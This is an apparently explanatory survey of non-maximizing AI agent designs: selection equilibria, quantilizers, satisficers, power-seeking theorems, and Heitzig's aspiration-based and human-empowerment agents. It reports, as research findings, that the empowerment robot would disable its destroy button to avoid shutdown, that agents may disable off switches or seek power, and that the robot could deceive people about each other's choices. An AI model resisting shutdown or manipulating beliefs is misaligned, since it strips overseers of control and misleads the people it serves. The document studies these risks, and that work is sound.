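The game has two selection equilibria. The family waits in both, while the car maintains its speed in one and decelerates in the other. Lowering the car's standard to 0 adds a third equilibrium, in which the car stops and the family crosses.

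When the family crosses, none of the car's options yields a payoff of 5, so its selection function returns an empty set, and the designer has to decide what the car should do. If the car then treats every option as acceptable, stopping for the family becomes an equilibrium, but the car might also drive into them. A safer rule is to accept any option whose payoff is at least that of a fixed option, such as stopping. Stopping always passes this test, so the set is never empty, and when the family crosses, stopping is the only option that passes.

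Hedges and colleagues apply the test to actions instead of results because some agents care how a result comes about. Suppose three judges choose between contestants A and B by majority vote, and each judge only wants to vote for the winner. If two judges vote for A and the third votes for B, the third judge passes a test based on results, because A wins whatever that judge does. But voting for B is still a mistake, because the judge could have voted for the winner. All eight combinations of votes are equilibria under a test based on results, but only the two unanimous ones are under selection equilibrium.

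### What happens to a group

In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* (2023), Cleo Nardo develops this approach with AI safety in mind. Nardo points out that a group of agents can be treated as a single agent whose options are combinations of the members' actions and whose acceptable options are the group's equilibria.

A group of agents may lack properties that all its members have. Two maximizers in the prisoner's dilemma both defect, although both prefer mutual cooperation, so together they don't maximize either one's payoff. Two maximizers may also have no pure equilibrium, even if each always has an acceptable option when it acts alone. Similarly, two quantilizers with q = 0.1 do not together form a quantilizer with q = 0.1, because they can make a joint action 100 times as likely as it is under their base distributions.

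Nardo asks whether a satisficer would cooperate with a quantilizer in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the satisficer accepts any payoff of at least 3, and the quantilizer's base distribution cooperates 90% of the time. If q is 0.1 or less, the quantilizer accepts only defection, so they can't both cooperate. If q is higher, it accepts both actions, and mutual cooperation is a selection equilibrium.

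But this answer leaves out most of what a designer would want to know. The quantilizer defects 91% of the time if q is 0.11 and only 11% of the time if q is 0.9, even though its set of acceptable actions is the same in both cases. A selection function of this kind returns a set without probabilities, and the quantilizer's guarantee is entirely about probabilities. The framework can therefore be used to find which outcomes are stable, but not how likely a disaster is.

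Nardo also considers agents that are exact copies of each other. The usual definition is based on what an agent would get if it alone changed its action. An agent that knows its partner is a copy might instead compare the outcome if both cooperate with the outcome if both defect. Two maximizers that reason this way cooperate. Nardo describes this part of the theory as speculative.

### Is it all maximizing anyway?

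One objection to higher-order game theory is that a utility function can describe the same behavior. A satisficing car, for example, maximizes a utility that is 1 when its action is acceptable and 0 when it isn't.

Hedges and colleagues prove that this translation works for any game where every player always has an acceptable action. They give each player a payoff of 1 for an acceptable action and 0 for any other. A player who gets 1 can't do better, and a player who gets 0 can always switch to an acceptable action and get 1. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the new game are therefore exactly the selection equilibria of the original.

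They reply that the two descriptions give the same choices but different causes. The translated payoffs must also be recalculated for every new game, whereas the selection function stays the same. For example, the diner who orders the second most expensive wine chooses the $30 one when the wines are $20, $30 and $40. If the restaurant runs out of the $40 wine, the diner chooses the $20 one, even though the $30 wine is still available. No fixed ranking of the three wines produces both choices, but a single selection function does.

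The objection is good if the aim is only to list the equilibria of a known game, but weaker if the aim is to design an agent. A maximizer with payoffs of 1 and 0 is indifferent between all the actions that a quantilizer might take, so it could always take the most harmful one. The translation preserves the set of acceptable actions but not the random draw that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on.

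### Satisficers and power

Researchers who worry about maximizers often argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power, because power helps it achieve the goal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that satisficers and quantilizers can also tend to seek power, even though they don't try to get as much as they can.

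Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survives in the other four.

A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives if death is worth 0. If death is worth 5 or 10, one of the fruits is also acceptable, so the satisficer survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the six cases and equally likely in the other four.

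Averaged over the six cases, both agents die one third of the time, as would an agent that chose at random or one that tried to get the lowest utility. The agents tend to survive because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die, not because of how hard they optimize. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. They call going right power-seeking because a living player has more options than a dead one.

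The result applies to agents whose choices change when the utilities change, so it doesn't cover an agent that always goes left. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods will produce more agents of the kind their theorem covers, because a method that can teach an agent many tasks can also direct it toward many outcomes. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove people will build agents that seek power over the world.

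Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the 2021 theorems by Turner and colleagues that this work generalizes. An agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them, so a result about most rearrangements is little help in predicting what a particular agent will do. Keeping options open also falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent might want more options so that it can help people or save whales.

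Thorstad's main example replaces an agent's shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will choose to enter it. Designers could then make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an agent would value all these states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behavior.

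The same thing can happen in the Pac-Man example. If death by each of ten differently colored ghosts counts as a separate outcome, there are ten ways to die and two to survive. A maximizer with a different utility for each outcome survives under only one sixth of the possible arrangements of those utilities. Top-k rules have the same weakness.

This criticism applies to both maximizers and satisficers, so it isn't a reason to think satisficing is safer. If counting outcomes is a good reason to expect maximizers to seek power, it is also a reason to expect satisficers to.

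Quantilizers are different because Turner and Tadepalli's result for them assumes a base distribution in which every option is equally likely, whereas Taylor's proposal relies on one that the designer trusts. If people in the agent's position would disable its off switch once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most once in 1,000, whatever its utility function. Most of this protection comes from basing the distribution on human behavior, and little would remain if the designer used a uniform distribution over everything the agent could do.

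## Agents told to reach a target range, with people around them

A quantilizer still ranks actions by utility, on the assumption that more is always better. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents without that assumption. The user names a quantity and a range it should fall in, and overshooting the range is as much a failure as falling short of it. For example, an agent that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP.

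Simon's house seller has no such upper limit, so a satisficer can maximize without breaking the rule. An upper limit makes sense for a temperature but little sense for a house price. The user also sets the range, whereas an aspiration learner adjusts its aspiration level based on its own past payoffs.

### Passing the target from step to step

Suppose an agent has one action worth 2 and another worth 8, and its target is an average of 5. It can meet the target by taking each action half the time. In general, it takes the higher-valued action with probability (target − lower value)/(higher value − lower value). If the target is any average from 4 to 6, it can take the higher-valued action anywhere from one third to two thirds of the time.

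In a longer task, the agent needs a new target after every step. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* gives the example of a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transportation, which has a one in three chance of arriving after closing time, or stay home. At the market, it buys either three or six apples. Before it leaves, the robot calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each action.

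| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transportation | 2 | 4 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

If the target is an average of 2.5 apples, the robot can proceed as follows.

1. For each action, it finds the achievable average closest to 2.5. This is 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transportation and 0 for staying home.
2. It picks one action whose number is no higher than the target and one whose number is no lower, such as staying home and walking.
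3. It chooses between them with probabilities that give an average of 2.5. Here it walks with probability 5/6.
4. It adopts the chosen action's number as its new target. If it walks, it needs three apples, so it buys three.

The robot could also take public transportation, without mixing it with another option, because this alone can achieve an average of 2.5 apples. The achievable averages range from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Since it reaches the market two thirds of the time, its overall average is two thirds of 3.75, or 2.5.

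This procedure always produces the right average if the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct, but individual outcomes can still be far from the target. For example, an agent told to restore the preindustrial climate could meet its target on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The agent therefore also needs a sensible way to pick the actions it randomizes between.

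### Using the remaining freedom

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extended the method to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The target is then a region in a space with dimensions for apples, oranges and cost.

With two quantities, the achievable averages form a polygon that may have many corners. The agent simplifies the problem by finding three reference plans (d + 1 for d quantities) whose average results form a triangle that overlaps the target region. At each step, it picks one action freely and, for each corner of the triangle, another action that can pull the average toward that corner. It then calculates probabilities for these actions that keep the average inside the target region and make the free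 choice as likely as possible.

Safety criteria can guide the agent's free choice. Dima and colleagues propose several, including "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or wanted to. If the result of every action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open to the agent, so an agent that avoids high values also avoids gathering too many options. Another criterion penalizes departures from a default policy, which the agent might have learned by watching people.

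Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these scores, because a safety score can be as flawed as any other objective. Their agent is instead less likely to choose actions with bad scores.

Simpler criteria can fail badly. The SatisfIA team worked through an example in which an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. The team had hoped that two penalties would prevent extreme actions. Instead, a penalty on targets near the edge of what was achievable made the agent pick six apples on each of the first two days. A penalty on large daily harvests made it do nothing for four days, then pick two, six and six.

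Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm's average result falls inside the target region whenever the region is achievable. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that no state can recur, and that the agent knows the probability of every result of every action. Most of the planning takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. Finding the reference plans also seems fast, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

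### Learning to hit a target

The project started with agents that learned from experience instead of planning. During a two-month internship with Heitzig, a researcher modified Q-learning so that agents aimed for a set average payoff instead of the highest one.

In the simplest version, the agent aims at each step for a point a fixed fraction of the way from its worst option to its best. This worked predictably in bandit problems, where an action affects only the immediate payoff. But if a reward of 20 requires two good choices in a row, an agent that aims for half at each step gets only a quarter of the reward on average, so a user who wants a particular total can't know which fraction to ask for.

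Later versions passed a target from step to step. They showed promise in bandit problems but did worse in more complex settings, including an empty grid where the agent only had to find the exit. Even in a bandit problem, the agents began by underestimating what they could earn. Although they were designed not to maximize reward, they took the most rewarding actions early in each episode, whatever their target was, and overshot it. Later in training, they compensated by avoiding rewards toward the end of each episode.

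Learning to hit a target is harder than learning to maximize because the agent needs accurate values, not just the right ranking. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 8, but the agent estimates them at 1 and 4. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 3 picks the better one two thirds of the time, which would average 3 if its estimates were right, but the true average is 6.

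The team then switched to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues later mentioned preliminary experiments in which learning looked viable for a single quantity.

### When a partner adapts

The guarantee depends on fixed probabilities, and another agent can change them. Suppose one action is worth 8 only because a partner cooperates, and the partner becomes less generous once it sees how the agent behaves. If the 8 drops to 4, an equal mix with the action worth 2 yields 3 instead of 5. Correcting the agent's model doesn't solve the problem, because no mix of 2 and 4 averages 5. If the user asked for 4 to 6, the agent can still reach 4, but only by always taking the better action, as a maximizer would.

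Two target agents can also mislead each other. Suppose both play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and want to average 2. Each assumes that the other will cooperate with the same probability, q, as in the last round. To average 2, each should then cooperate with probability (4q − 1)/(1 + q), or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. The table shows each agent's chance of cooperating and its average payoff.

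| Round | Both start at 50% | Both start at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 2.25 | 30%, 1.81 |
| 2 | 67%, 2.56 | 15%, 1.44 |
| 3 and later | 100%, 3 | 0%, 1 |

When the agents start out cooperating 50% of the time, each gets more than its target. Each then cooperates more often to lower its own payoff, but this raises the other's. When they start at 30%, each gets less than its target, so each defects more often and makes the other's shortfall worse. Both would average 2 if they each cooperated 38% of the time, but if they start above or below that rate, they move further from it. A target range of 2 to 3 would make mutual cooperation acceptable to both, though they could still end up defecting.

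A partner that reacts by a known, fixed rule is easier to handle. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, for example, the designer can include the agent's last move in the model of the world, and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee fails when the partner changes its rule or reacts to the agent's probabilities in a way the model leaves out.

If each of two competing agents only wants to earn more than the other, they might keep raising their payoffs until both are maximizing. Heitzig answers that each improvement can be half the size of the one before, so the payoffs never rise by more than a fixed amount in total. But this requires both agents to hold back. If a rival keeps improving by the same amount, the agent must either keep up or miss its goal.

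Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, last updated in April 2024, proposes research on mixed populations of maximizing and non-maximizing agents. The research would examine which patterns of behavior these populations settle into and when a small change tips them from one pattern to another. The agenda also proposes designing non-maximizers that jointly punish maximizers and can survive evolutionary competition. No results on mixed populations appear to have come out so far. None of the five posts in the project's series, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, mentions other agents in its title.

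### Is maximization the real problem?

In the comments on Heitzig's agenda, a reader named Seth called optimization a red herring. He argued that the danger comes from any highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours. Such an agent has a reason to gain power whether it wants as much of something as possible or only a certain amount. If it turned 10% of the world into paperclips and the rest into other things we don't care about, we would be no better off than with a maximizer.

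Heitzig replied that people might survive if an agent turned only 10% of the world into paperclips, but not if it used everything. He agreed that power would be useful to non-maximizers too, but he had yet to see a formal argument that they would seek it as often as maximizers do. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about satisficers is roughly this kind of argument, though its reliance on counting outcomes is a weakness.

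He also denied that the solution could be to match an AI system's goals to people's, because people's goals conflict and no system can match those of everyone it affects. Seth partly agreed and suggested that the main danger is unbounded goals. But even an agent that wants exactly one billion paperclips might get rid of humanity to be surer of reaching that number. Heitzig answered that his agents' targets include a probability of success well below 100%, so they have no reason to make success as certain as possible.

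This answer removes one motive for extreme plans but doesn't rule them out. If the agent must succeed with a probability of 90–95%, a harmful plan with a 92% chance of success meets the target as well as a harmless one. Only the safety criteria favor the harmless plan. Heitzig regards giving up maximization as necessary but not sufficient, and he also wants to stop any agent, human or AI, from gaining too much power.

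### A robot that gives people more options

An agent that can't share everyone's goals could try to keep many goals within everyone's reach. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot designed to do this without guessing what anybody wants. Unlike SatisfIA's agents, it maximizes something, though only softly.

The robot considers every goal a person might have and estimates the probability that the person would achieve it. The person's power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the squares of these probabilities. A person who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty has three bits of power. Squaring favors reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives zero bits.

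To compare situations that involve several people, the robot divides 1 by each person's sum, adds the results, and prefers the lower total. Two people with two certain options each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, the total is above 1 however many options the other gains. The robot therefore never has a reason to take away one person's last choice just to give someone else more.

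The robot also needs a model of how people behave, and Heitzig and Potham make these assumptions:

- A person sometimes acts out of habit, which includes following social norms, and otherwise makes a quantal response.
- Each person has fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and these may be wrong.
- People expect the worst from the robot. Of all the actions it hasn't ruled out, they assume it will take the one that is worst for their goal.

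Heitzig and Potham include the pessimism about the robot because it gives the robot a reason to make commitments; they don't defend it as realistic. Suppose a person wants either task A or task B done, and the robot has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person presses one at random, gets the right task half the time, and has −1 bit of power. If the robot just does task A, the person has 0 bits. If the robot labels the buttons and promises to obey, a person with λ = 3 presses the right one 95% of the time and has about 0.9 bits. A person who presses the right one less than 71% of the time would have more power, by this measure, if the robot picked a task itself.

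These assumptions also let the robot predict people's behavior before it chooses its own, so it doesn't have to work out which of several equilibria everyone will reach. But its decisions then depend heavily on its estimate of λ. The table shows how many bits a person gains from a menu in which each option achieves a different goal.

| Options | λ = 3 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 19 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
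| 100 | 1.5 | −1.1 |

The best number of options is nineteen for a person with λ = 3 and six for a person with λ = 2. A robot that overestimates λ overwhelms people with options and overestimates how much it has helped them. Heitzig and Potham warn that flawed training could produce this sort of "wishful thinking".

### The soft choice rule and the test

The robot gives each action a long-term score, Q, which is always negative and is better the closer it is to zero. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

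(−Q)^(−β)

where β sets how strongly it favors the better ones. In the test below, β rises to 5 over the course of training. An action with a score of −1 is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as one with −2, so if these are the only two, the robot picks the worse one 3% of the time. Unlike under the logit rule, doubling every score changes nothing.

Heitzig and Potham chose a soft rule partly because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and fully maximizing it might sacrifice those aspects. But a soft rule also makes accidents possible. In one of their examples, a robot collects switches, some of which could destroy the world, and it always has some chance of flipping one of those. A robot that allows for its own mistakes eventually stops collecting. A lower β makes it stop sooner, but also makes it more likely to collect another switch by accident.

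Heitzig and Potham tested the robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and the person's goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help someone without knowing their goal. But the robot trained in a single layout with a simulated person who behaved as its model assumed, so the test gives no evidence of how it would cope with people who behave differently.

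Their analysis of simple cases also predicts that a robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently stop it from helping. If the robot considers itself very useful, it may disable both.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised measure from a set of axioms and again found that the robot would usually prevent its own destruction. Other predictions changed. With a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, the 2026 robot asks for confirmation once before it obeys an order, rather than twice like the 2025 robot, because the two versions count delay slightly differently. Heitzig and Potham took the model of human behavior as given and left larger tests to later work.

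### More than one person

An assistant that works for one user can easily harm others nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that assistants harmed a bystander in 27–96% of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in identical layouts, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts everyone's power, which should help, but their grid test had only one person in it, so it could not show whether it does.

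Counting everyone's power can also give the robot a reason to deceive people. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with two people, A and B, who each have one goal. Each person's chance of achieving their goal depends on both people's choices. Each cell gives A's chance first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 75%, 75% | 33%, 100% |
| A defects | 100%, 33% | 17%, 17% |

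As in Chicken, each person does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. The robot's total is then 10, because the person with a 33% chance counts for 9. The robot would prefer to make each of them falsely believe that the other will defect, because both then cooperate and the total falls to 3.6.

Heitzig and Potham think it's unclear whether this is a fault, since the robot manipulates beliefs only when doing so increases people's total power. They suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people expect of each other and what it predicts they will do. Without such a penalty, the deception could backfire when the same people meet again. Each has now seen the other cooperate and does better by defecting against a cooperator. If both defect, their chances drop to 17%, and the robot won't predict this unless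 its model includes how people change their minds.
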